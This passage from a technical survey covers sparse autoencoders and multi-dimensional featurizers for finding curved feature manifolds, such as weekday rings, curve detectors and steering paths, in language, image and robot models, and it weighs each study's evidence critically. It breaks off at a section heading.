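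However, four active atoms provide only one per shape, whereas the span dimensions of four randomly chosen shapes add up to 10.5 on average. Four atoms can't rebuild most of these sums exactly, so the peak is a best compromise rather than a precise reconstruction. The test was also probably easier than it would be on a real model. The span dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so the data were not quite in superposition by the researchers' own definition, although randomly placed subspaces do overlap.

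### Years and weekdays in Llama

For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. They trained five types of SAE on activations from 500 million tokens of text: the standard design with a penalty on strengths, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active atoms per batch of tokens instead of per token. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first atoms must also reconstruct the activations without the rest. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the main analysis kept only the SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance.

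They obtained the manifolds by filling in templates with different values, such as 150 temperatures in "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". In the directions of greatest variance, weekdays formed a circle, 199 years formed a helix, and about 900 colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. They then repeated the capture test. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, the explained variance kept rising as they allowed more atoms, and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the dimension of the manifolds' spans. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

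That reading is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than in the synthetic test, because each shape's true contribution was known there but is not known in Llama. For example, the weekday prompts also varied the time of day, and some of the extra atoms may represent that.

The researchers also plotted *tuning curves*, which show how strongly an atom responds at each position on a manifold. Neuroscientists draw the same curves for cells. On the years manifold, the ten most responsive atoms of each SAE had smooth, overlapping curves. Most SAEs had some atoms that fired every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. This looks like a population code for position on a helix, but the linear-feature account would also predict it if "ends in 7" and "the 1980s" were two ordinary features, each with its own direction.

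For weekdays, they sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space in which the days vary most, passed each point through the SAEs, and coloured it by its most active atom. The space split into regions for the different days, which TopK atoms divided by angle and standard SAE atoms divided with straight boundaries. But we would also expect a separate atom for each day under the linear account, so we learn more from these maps about the SAEs than about the ring. Temperature is a better example, because it has no natural list of values. Goodfire's companion article, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature manifold and an atom for extreme heat at the other, but a reader couldn't tell from either label that the two belong to one scale.

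### Grouping atoms by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, researchers have to find the atoms that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions, but this can fail because two atoms that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and atoms on opposite sides of a tiled ring point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms fire together.

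They began by reducing each atom's strength to on or off, with $s_i = 1$ if atom $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't. To many such patterns they fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct tie between atoms $i$ and $j$ when all other atoms are held fixed. If $J_{ij} = 0.5$, the odds that atom $i$ is active are $e^{4 \times 0.5} \approx 7.4$ times as high when atom $j$ is active as when it isn't, and $J_{ij} = -0.5$ lowers them by the same factor. An ordinary correlation mixes direct ties with indirect ones. For example, atoms for "snow" and "heating bills" may often fire together only because both go with "winter". Once the model includes the "winter" atom, the coupling between them can be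 zero.

The researchers then clustered the atoms by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign. Atoms that always exclude each other can then end up in the same group, as they should if they tile one manifold. The signs later help distinguish capture, where couplings within a group are mostly positive, from shattering, where they are mostly negative, and dilution, where they are mixed. Finally, they tested whether a few directions explained most of the variation in a group's strengths, as would be the case for a low-dimensional shape.

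On the synthetic data, this procedure recovered the true groups, most clearly with 8 to 16 active atoms. In a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, it found groups the researchers already knew about, for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not looked for, for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

The evidence that the Ising model is needed is weak. The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not separate the three groups. The Ising couplings did, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is.

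Bhalla and colleagues call all such grouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to more than one thing, which makes it harder to see which atoms fire together, and a group can be no better than the tiling it is built from. Clustering also works best under capture or shattering, where the signs agree, but the trained SAEs showed dilution. Goodfire would rather build new architectures designed to find manifolds from the start.

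### Atoms spent on a common manifold

Atoms that tile a manifold are unavailable for anything else. Michaud and colleagues modelled how far this could go. Suppose feature $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations and the SAE gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ atoms. If every atom serves one feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

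where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ with $n_i$ atoms. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one atom, and a second brings no gain. On a manifold, further atoms may keep helping.

To solve the model, they let the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and gave each feature with $n$ atoms the loss $n^{-\beta}$. The total loss is lowest when one more atom would reduce it by the same amount whichever feature received it, which gives $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta > \alpha$, the benefit of adding atoms to a common manifold shrinks quickly, and the number of features with at least one atom grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger represents only about five times as many features.

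In a numerical simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple. With 100 million atoms, the best allocation covered only 3 million features and used the other 97 million atoms on the manifold.

Whether this happens in practice depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose values nobody knows for real networks. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is low enough for the problem to occur. But when the points lay at varying distances from the centre, their SAEs did not tile them, and the gain from adding atoms stopped at about $2d$ atoms for a $d$-dimensional feature, two per axis in opposite directions. The researchers consider this the strongest reason to doubt that the problem arises in practice.

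Their estimate of $\alpha$ may be too pessimistic. In public SAEs for Google's Gemma models, they found that activation frequency is inversely proportional to an atom's rank raised to a power of 0.57 to 0.74, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula that power is $1+\alpha$. Taken literally, the measured slopes make $\alpha$ negative, the harmless case.

They also looked for crowding directly by checking for atoms with nearly identical neighbours, which atoms packed onto one small manifold should have. SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had few such atoms. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may be duplicates, so it remains an open question whether SAEs crowd atoms onto manifolds.

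### What each design assumes

The straight and angular boundaries on the weekday maps reflect the design of each SAE's encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE's encoder fixes the shape of the region in which an atom can be active, and hence the kind of concept that one atom can pick out. In ReLU and JumpReLU designs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so one atom can pick out only a concept that is linearly separable from the rest. TopK keeps only the most strongly activated atoms, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But fixing the number of active atoms builds in the assumption that all concepts have the same dimension.

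They tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and some farther out. They scored detectors by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one, because no straight line separates the inner cluster from the others. A ring alone doesn't cause this problem, since a straight line can cut off any arc of a circle, but a faint "Wednesday" close to the centre would.

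The test of the second assumption used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE left less than 20% of a cluster's variance unexplained only when it had more active atoms than the cluster had dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE without either assumption, called SpaDE. It measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and describes the activation as a weighted average of a few of them. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. However, their experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues prove that averages of points cannot separate manifolds that are added together. Each learned point represents a combination, such as "Wednesday in a French text". Seven days and five languages therefore require 35 points, whereas separate atoms for each day and each language would total 12. In Llama, SpaDE explained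 only about 62% of the variance.

SAEs can also distort hierarchies of concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) considers concepts whose directions are perpendicular across levels ("animal" and "dog") but may overlap within a level ("dog" and "cat"). In a synthetic test with 11 parent concepts and 9 children, standard and BatchTopK SAEs tilted the children's atoms towards their parents' atoms. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels separate but pushed siblings' atoms away from each other.

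Their own design, MP-SAE, preserved both kinds of structure as long as siblings overlapped only moderately. It chooses the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so MP-SAE can find features that could not be found with a single linear reading of the activation. On four image models, it also reconstructed activations better than the other designs with the same number of active atoms.

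This procedure has a drawback on a ring. With one atom for each day of the week, a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday could be described as equal parts of the two. But if MP-SAE picks Wednesday first, at strength 0.90, the remainder is perpendicular to Wednesday and lies closest to Monday. The result, "Wednesday 0.90 plus Monday 0.42", is nearly accurate but harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues claim only that MP-SAE's assumptions suit hierarchies, not that it is a better SAE in general. Designs that switch atoms on in blocks assume flat subspaces instead.

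### Does tiling explain unstable dictionaries?

Two SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 atoms on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Bhalla and colleagues attribute such differences to equally good tilings. To support this view, they compared different SAE designs and found that the atoms matched poorly, but the SAEs' descriptions of points on a given manifold matched well. However, some of that match would be expected from any SAEs that reconstruct the same points accurately.

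A more detailed study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly supports the idea. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts. About half of the atoms reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. The unstable atoms from different runs still occupied much the same subspace, as we would expect if each run used different directions to describe the same region.

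Two details count against curves as the main cause. Gerasimov and colleagues treat atoms as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Any two tilings of a circle by four or more evenly spaced atoms pass that test, so a tiled ring of weekdays would count as stable. Only manifolds that span more dimensions could easily fail it. The unstable atoms also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or the model's predictions, so any manifolds they tile are mostly of minor importance.

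Instability doesn't require curves either. Gerasimov and colleagues generated each data point by adding eight of 100 fixed directions, each at strength 1. Twenty of the 100 directions lay in a single plane. These data fit the linear-feature account exactly. SAEs recovered the 80 directions outside the plane in almost every run, but the atoms for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

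The share of unstable atoms also depends on the SAE's design. At a similar number of active atoms, 0.3% of atoms were unstable in a standard SAE and 9.8% in a TopK SAE, although the standard one reconstructed the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose had found the same contrast. In a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts, most atoms were unstable.

Too little training data is another possible cause. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. More data may not entirely remove the problem, since the unstable share in the GPT-2 study levelled off at about 8%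 even with 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features under certain conditions, including that training finds the best dictionary and that this dictionary is unique apart from the order of its atoms. An evenly filled ring breaks the uniqueness condition because rotating the whole tiling leaves the loss unchanged. Tiling could therefore in principle cause instability on its own, but the experiments don't show how much of the observed instability it causes.

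### Does tiling explain brittle steering?

Researchers often steer a model by adding one atom's direction to its activations, but the results are often weak or erratic. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this moves the activation off the manifold instead of along it. For example, if the days of the week lie on a ring of radius 1, adding the Thursday atom at strength 3 to the Wednesday activation turns it 39 of the 51 degrees towards Thursday, but leaves it 3.7 times as far from the centre as the activation for any day.

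The linear-feature account predicts a similar failure. If the days are separate directions, the same push leaves Wednesday in place and adds an abnormally strong Thursday. Under both accounts, subtracting Wednesday while adding Thursday at normal strength fixes the problem, so brittle steering by a single atom isn't evidence for one account over the other.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest push along an atom that raised a model's rate of refusing requests by ten percentage points. Atoms with many close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 in the 2B model at the same layer. Their explanation is that a push along one atom also pushes along its neighbours, which may favour the same behaviour.

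That partly fits tiling, because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions, but a group of related linear features would behave the same way. Steering strength also matters, since Khan and colleagues had to discard about 24% of the outputs at one layer as degenerate text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites evidence that steering quality also depends strongly on selecting suitable features.

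A direct test would steer the same activations towards the same target in two ways, along the manifold and along a single atom, and compare the side effects when both are equally successful. Bhalla and colleagues steered only between averages, while Khan and colleagues steered only along single atoms and left side effects for later work.

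## Image models described by blocks of directions

Bhalla and colleagues had to regroup an SAE's atoms after training, but in June 2026 Fel and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, built the groups in from the start. Their *block-sparse featurizers* divide the dictionary into blocks of a few atoms and switch each block on or off as a unit. An active block can use its atoms in any combination. The team designed the method for the structured-function account and tried it on image models, where many features, such as the angle of a curve or the height of the sun, vary continuously.

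### Counting blocks instead of atoms

On the structured-function account, a featurizer must identify which features are present in an activation and locate a point on the manifold of each one. Sparsity helps only with the first task, because few features are present at once but nothing makes a point's coordinates likely to be zero. On the ring of weekdays, for example, Wednesday has the coordinates (−0.22, 0.97), while a point at 90 degrees has (0, 1). A penalty on nonzero coordinates would count Wednesday as twice as complex as the other point, only because of where the axes lie.

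Fel and colleagues turn this into a derivation. They assume that each feature occupies a flat subspace of $b$ dimensions, so that

$$x = \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g z_g + \varepsilon .$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the $b$ atoms of block $g$, the vector $z_g$ holds the feature's coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Under the prior, block $g$ is active with probability $\pi$ and inactive with probability $1-\pi$. When it is active, its coordinates are uniformly distributed over a ball of volume $V$.

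The most probable code for a given $x$ has to balance a good fit against this prior. In the logarithm of the prior, each inactive block contributes $\log(1-\pi)$ and each active block contributes $\log(\pi/V)$, wherever in the ball its coordinates lie. Switching a block on therefore has a fixed price $\lambda$, and the most probable code minimizes

$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big).$$

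Suppose $\pi$ is 0.01 and the ball has radius 2. A single atom then costs $6.0\,\sigma^2$, a three-dimensional block costs $8.1\,\sigma^2$, and three atoms switched on separately cost $17.9\,\sigma^2$. A bigger block has to earn its higher price through a better fit, but it is much cheaper than the same number of separate atoms. (The exact prices depend on the units of measurement, because the calculation compares a probability with a density.)

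The derivation specifies what to count if features are $b$-dimensional. With $b=1$ it gives the ordinary count of active atoms, so researchers can't use it to determine which $b$ is right.

### Three versions of the method

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too slow in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. All three compute the coordinates in one linear step and allow negative values, because a ReLU would confine the weekday block to the quarter of the ring where both coordinates are positive. They also choose blocks by the length $\lVert z_g\rVert$, since the axes within a block are arbitrary. Rotating $u$ and $v$ changes Wednesday's coordinates but not its distance from the centre.

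- The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ longest blocks. With blocks of one atom it is a TopK SAE with signed strengths, which the researchers use as their baseline.
- The Grassmannian version keeps the atoms within each block perpendicular and of length 1. Its encoder reuses the decoder's atoms, multiplied by one learned scale.
- The group lasso version has no fixed $k$. It replaces $z_g$ with $\max(1 - \theta_g/\lVert z_g\rVert,\, 0)\, z_g$, where $\theta_g$ is a learned threshold, and training penalizes the sum of the lengths. With a threshold of 0.5, the code (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.4), which is shorter but at the same angle, and any block shorter than 0.5 becomes zero.

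The length of an active block measures how strongly the feature is present, like the strength of an SAE atom, and the block's coordinates identify which variety of the feature appears.

### Recovering known shapes from their sums

The researchers first tested the method on synthetic data. Much as Bhalla and colleagues had, they made each data point by adding up points from four features in a 128-dimensional space, but they used 128 features instead of 48. Half of the features were line segments and half were curved shapes. The features' span dimensions add up to nearly 240, more than the space's 128 dimensions, so these data were in superposition, unlike the earlier data.

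For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted whether the feature was present. They then measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in the feature's true contribution that this block alone reconstructed. For the SAE, they allowed as many atoms as the dimension of the feature's span. A method that knows the active subspaces in advance scores 0.99.

| Featurizer | Mean $R^2$ | Mean $R^2$ after repair |
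|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE and the mixture of factor analyzers are other recent featurizers with multi-dimensional units, and their inventors applied both to language models. SMixAE is similar to a block-sparse featurizer, but it shrinks negative values and selects its groups over a whole batch of data. Fel and colleagues removed the shrinking and selected groups separately for each data point, and these changes account for the improvement to 0.85.

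A more basic problem with the mixture of factor analyzers is that it assumes each activation comes from one of several flattened clouds. Suppose "Wednesday" contributes (1, 0) and "French text" contributes (0, 1), so the museum activation is their sum, (1, 1). A mixture with one cloud at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1) has to choose between them or average them with weights that add up to 1. Every such average lies on the line between the two points, and the one closest to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is half the correct length. The weights can represent uncertainty about which feature is present, but not the presence of both. Adding a cloud at (1, 1) would solve this case, but to handle every case this way, the mixture would need a cloud for every combination of day and language, as SpaDE does.

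To repair it, Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces the mixture had learned, chose several for each activation and fitted all their coordinates together. They call this a heuristic because it abandons the assumption the mixture was trained on. The score of 0.88 suggests that the mixture had found useful subspaces but combined them wrongly.

These data came from the same model that the researchers had used to derive block sparsity. The test therefore shows that training can find blocks where they exist, but not that real networks contain them.

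Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, independently ran a similar test of the Grassmannian version, with less favorable results. The Grassmannian version had a mean $R^2$ of 0.77, against 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Much of the gap came from the SAE's lack of groups, since its score rose to 0.65 when they grouped its atoms after training by when they fired. Blocks had a clearer advantage when some features tended to occur together, still scoring 0.77 against 0.59 for the best grouping method.

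They also found that blocks can split a manifold, much as SAE atoms do. Over ten training runs, some manifolds were represented by one block in some runs and by two in others, and the two blocks covered almost perpendicular directions. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and every feature was split when eight blocks were active instead of four. Jerpelea and Ananthram traced the splitting to early training, when two blocks begin to learn the same feature and then specialize in different parts of it. With a selection rule they designed to stop overlapping blocks from being active together, the share of manifolds recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

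In the opposite error, up to three unrelated linear features shared one three-dimensional block. Four attempts to train with blocks of several sizes all failed to sort the features into blocks that fitted them. Researchers therefore still have to fix the block size in advance, and a block with three active dimensions may hold one three-dimensional feature or three separate ones. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) tries to make blocks more coherent by using the objects in images as extra guidance during training. It reports more coherent meanings than three matched methods across all 75 groups in its comparison.

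### The shortest description of an image model

For a real network nobody knows the true features, so Fel and colleagues compared description lengths. They used DINOv3, an image model from Meta that learns without labels and divides each picture into patches. The number of bits needed to transmit one patch's activation is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

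The first term is the number of bits needed to name the $k$ active blocks out of $G$. The other terms are the bits needed for the blocks' coordinates $z$, the leftover error $r$, and the dictionary $D$, which is shared among $N$ activations. The researchers set the allowed error $\delta$ by adding rounding errors to DINOv3's activations until its performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation tolerated a loss of 20% of the variance, but depth estimation tolerated only about 10%.

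Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three atoms, the dictionary contains 3,000 atoms, and specifying 30 of them individually takes about 239 bits. Both descriptions also include 30 coordinates, so using blocks saves about 161 bits.

The Grassmannian version worked best with blocks of two to four atoms, the range mentioned earlier, for every number of blocks and active blocks that the researchers tried. The vanilla version worked best with one to three, so single atoms sometimes did as well as larger blocks. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the minimum are small, and they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

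Each comparison held the number of active units fixed, so identifying them took the same amount of information for blocks as for single atoms. The blocks' measured advantage therefore came from a smaller leftover error, which outweighed the information needed to record their extra coordinates. The SAEs never had more than 64 active atoms, whereas the block featurizers had up to 384 active coordinates. An SAE with more active atoms might have come closer, although identifying them would have taken more information.

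The result also depends on how the code assigns bits. The figure of 239 bits assumes that every set of 30 atoms is equally likely. In a real SAE, atoms that tile the same manifold rarely fire together, while related atoms often do, so a code that accounted for these patterns could use fewer bits. A supporter of blocks could fairly reply that such a code would itself be grouping atoms into blocks.

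The code also treats coordinates as if they formed a Gaussian cloud, which puts the structured account at a disadvantage. For a ring of radius 1 and an allowed squared error of 0.01 per coordinate, the code needs about 5.7 bits, while encoding the angle to the same accuracy would take about 3.4. If features lie on thin curves, the description lengths understate how many bits a method could save by using the curves' shape.

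### How many dimensions a visual feature uses

Some of a block's dimensions may go unused. Fel and colleagues measured this with the *stable rank*, which is 1 if a block's coordinates vary along a single direction and $b$ if they vary equally along all $b$ directions. Even in blocks of 16 atoms, the average stable rank was about 3, and they concluded that DINOv3's features typically have two to four dimensions.

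That number depends heavily on the measure. The strongest direction dominates the stable rank. The paper also reports the *effective rank*, which gives more weight to weaker directions. For the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, it was about ten dimensions in blocks of 16 atoms, or roughly 60 to 66% of the block size. A few directions therefore carry most of the variation in a typical block, but the others carry some too.

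To test whether the blocks are meaningful, the researchers also looked for the one block that best detected each class of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Blocks did better than SAE atoms, but the test favoured larger blocks because the researchers fitted a direction within each block to the class labels, which they could not do with a single atom. Maps of where blocks were active in a picture were also smoother than those for atoms, about five times as smooth for blocks of four with 64 active, as would be expected if a block combines atoms that each cover a small part of an object.

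A more specific test controlled the lighting. The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving artificial sun, then searched for blocks that followed the light. The length of one block tracked the amount of sunlight on every model, including a teapot and a cow, and another block tracked the shadows. These are convincing lighting features, but they aren't evidence for curved features over linear ones, because length is a single number and a fixed direction could represent brightness just as well.

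### Curve detectors as one manifold

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, is a better test of the structured account. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues showed that some of its early neurons respond to curves, each to a narrow range of orientations. Liv Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the same network and found atoms for orientations that the neurons did not cover. Together, the neurons and atoms cover the circle of possible orientations.

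Fel and colleagues found a single block of 16 atoms that was active at every orientation. They then showed the network artificial curves turned through a full circle and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ at each angle $\theta$. Any such closed path is a sum of Fourier modes,

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right),$$

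where $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed vectors. While the curve in the picture turns once, mode $\omega$ goes around its own loop $\omega$ times. The first three modes carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all orientations. The second is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which may explain why some of the neurons respond to both.

The path has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but three modes can span six directions. A block of two to four atoms, the best size for DINOv3, would therefore have been too small to hold the path.

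A Fourier sum can describe any path, so the researchers checked that the higher modes were not noise. They kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same strength, and ran the result through the block. With this input, the second and third modes each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. By contrast, these modes accounted for 26% and 17% of the variance in the network's own response, even more than in the block's output.

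So the higher modes are real, but separate orientation detectors would produce them too. If many neurons are spaced evenly around the circle, and each responds with the positive part of a cosine centred on its preferred orientation, their joint activity traces a path with 84% of its variance in the first mode and 15% in the second. Narrower responses shift more of the variance into the higher modes. The noise test doesn't rule this out. Fel and colleagues regard the large number of SAE atoms as an artifact of the SAE, but these neurons also tile the circle, and they are part of the network itself. Their block is a more convenient description of the whole family of detectors. To show that the network treats the family as one feature, Fel and colleagues would have to examine how later layers combine the neurons.

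### Steering images along a path

If a block represents the varieties of a concept, changing its value should change the variety but not the concept. Fel and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held one block at a chosen value during generation. Different values produced differently twisted pretzels. To avoid unnatural values, they used only points that the model's activations had reached, or fitted a flexible grid to those points and moved along it. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a grid of hats in which the brim's angle, the crown's shape and the hat's direction change gradually from one picture to the next.

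These images show that the block affects what the model draws, but they are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how well SAE atoms would have produced the same effect. The path through the block also had to come from the fitted grid, because the block is flat and doesn't indicate which of its points are natural.

In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) measured directly how far such paths depart from a straight line. They used FLUX.1, another text-to-image model, and wrote five prompts for each of ten attributes. For hair, the prompts asked for straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. All five images started from the same random noise, so only the attribute differed. The researchers then recorded what one layer added to the activations. When they deleted that layer's contribution, the attribute no longer appeared as prompted.

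A score from 0 to 1 measured how much of the displacement from the first prompt to each of the three intermediate prompts was perpendicular to the straight line between the first and last prompts. The score was above 0.4 for every attribute and usually above 0.7. This rules out a single direction with varying strength, but it doesn't establish a curve, because the score would be 0.87 if the five kinds of hair had unrelated, perpendicular directions of equal length.

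The more useful evidence comes from a curve that they fitted to the activations. Their method, KANSteer, reduces each activation $x$ to one coordinate $e(x)$ and learns a path $\gamma$ that turns the coordinate back into a point in activation space. To steer by an amount $\alpha$, it adds

$$\gamma(e(x) + \alpha) - \gamma(e(x)).$$

If the path is straight, the vector that changes the hair's curliness is the same at every starting point, as in ordinary steering, but if the path bends, the vector depends on how curly the hair already is.

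Over the full range of prompts, the best straight line accounted for 75% of the variation in the learned path for hair curliness and 86% for facial expression. The path for human age was close to linear. On new images, the learned paths left an average of 47% of the change between prompts unexplained, compared with 62% for straight lines.

The bend nevertheless made a visible difference to steering. Steering along a fixed direction tended to leave the hair straight and then suddenly make it curly, while steering along the curved path produced wavy hair in between. Butt and colleagues report a distance of 28.6 for the curved paths and 47.9 for straight ones, on a standard measure that compares steered images with directly prompted ones (lower is better).

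They also fitted paths to only the first three prompts and steered beyond them. The path for hair still produced curly and coily hair, and the average distance across attributes was 61.7, compared with 89.1 for straight lines. This supports an ordered structure, because if the five hair types were unrelated features, the first three could not be used to predict what comes after "wavy". It is little evidence about curvature, because KANSteer's path is designed to become a straight line outside the fitted range.

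### Beyond images and flat blocks

Images may suit blocks unusually well. Fel, Kowal and Byun point out that pictures are projections of a three-dimensional world, which may be why so many visual features seem to have two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language or video poorly if applied directly, and they expect other kinds of data to need other units.

One candidate is the bilinear autoencoder, which Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, developed for finding curved features. Where an SAE atom responds to a single dot product, a unit in a bilinear autoencoder responds to a weighted sum of squares,

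$$z_i = \sum_j \lambda_j\, (v_j \cdot x)^2 ,$$

where the directions $v_j$ and weights $\lambda_j$ are fixed after training. With $u$ and $v$ as the directions and both weights equal to 1, the result is 1 for every day on the weekday ring. It is the squared length of a block. Unequal weights turn the circle into an ellipse, and a negative weight makes a unit that responds to one direction only in the absence of another.

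Researchers can read these shapes from the weights without running any text through the model. Dooms and Gauderis found a subspace in which the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and another in which shades of meaning of "new" formed a triangle. But squaring discards signs. On a ring of months centred on zero, a unit that uses only the plane of the ring would give January and July the same value.

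*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a small language model, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. The paper compared units made of a single square, units that combined a few squares from a shared list, and units with no such restriction. Reconstruction improved from each kind to the next in every layer examined, as expected, because each kind includes the previous one as a special case.

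Five directions captured most of the combined units well, and many units needed only one, though a long tail had more complicated shapes. This suggests that the language model has many linear features and some nonlinear ones. However, the unrestricted units used nearly all the available directions, so the low dimensions partly reflect the restriction that Dooms and colleagues imposed. Individual units were also unstable. When the researchers changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, the units agreed by just 15 to 50%, although the subspace they covered together agreed by over 90%. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing a unit changes the model's output.

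*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of blocks with atoms outside pure image models. It uses models that choose a robot's movements from camera images, written instructions and the robot's state. The researchers trained SAEs, and featurizers with three-dimensional blocks, on the same 52 million activations. Some blocks responded to both images and words. One of these covered containers, with the words for different containers in different regions of the block.

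They then tried to make the robot reach for a different object from the one in its instructions by changing a few features. For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with one from a run in which the instructions named the other object, and measured how much of that effect the few features reproduced in new scenes. When they changed features of the noun in the instructions, blocks reproduced 84% of the effect and atoms 82%. When they changed features of the image, blocks reproduced 85% and atoms 97%. Blocks needed fewer features in both cases, but not fewer numbers, because each block contains three.

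Blocks did clearly better than atoms when the robot carried out the whole task. With a fixed change to the noun's features, the robot put the substituted object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with atoms. The stable rank in these models was higher than in DINOv3, at about 5.3 for blocks of 16, so the figure of two to four dimensions may not hold even for other models that process images.

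## Embedding models: testing for a fixed set of linear features

Block featurizers allow a feature to have several dimensions. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues instead assumed that every feature is a fixed direction, and worked out what researchers should see when they train SAEs of different sizes on different data. Their results are the strongest recent case for the linear-feature account.

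They tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, so search systems use these vectors to find related texts. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2, whose vectors have 3,072 entries, and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose vectors have 4,096.

### When only one list of features fits

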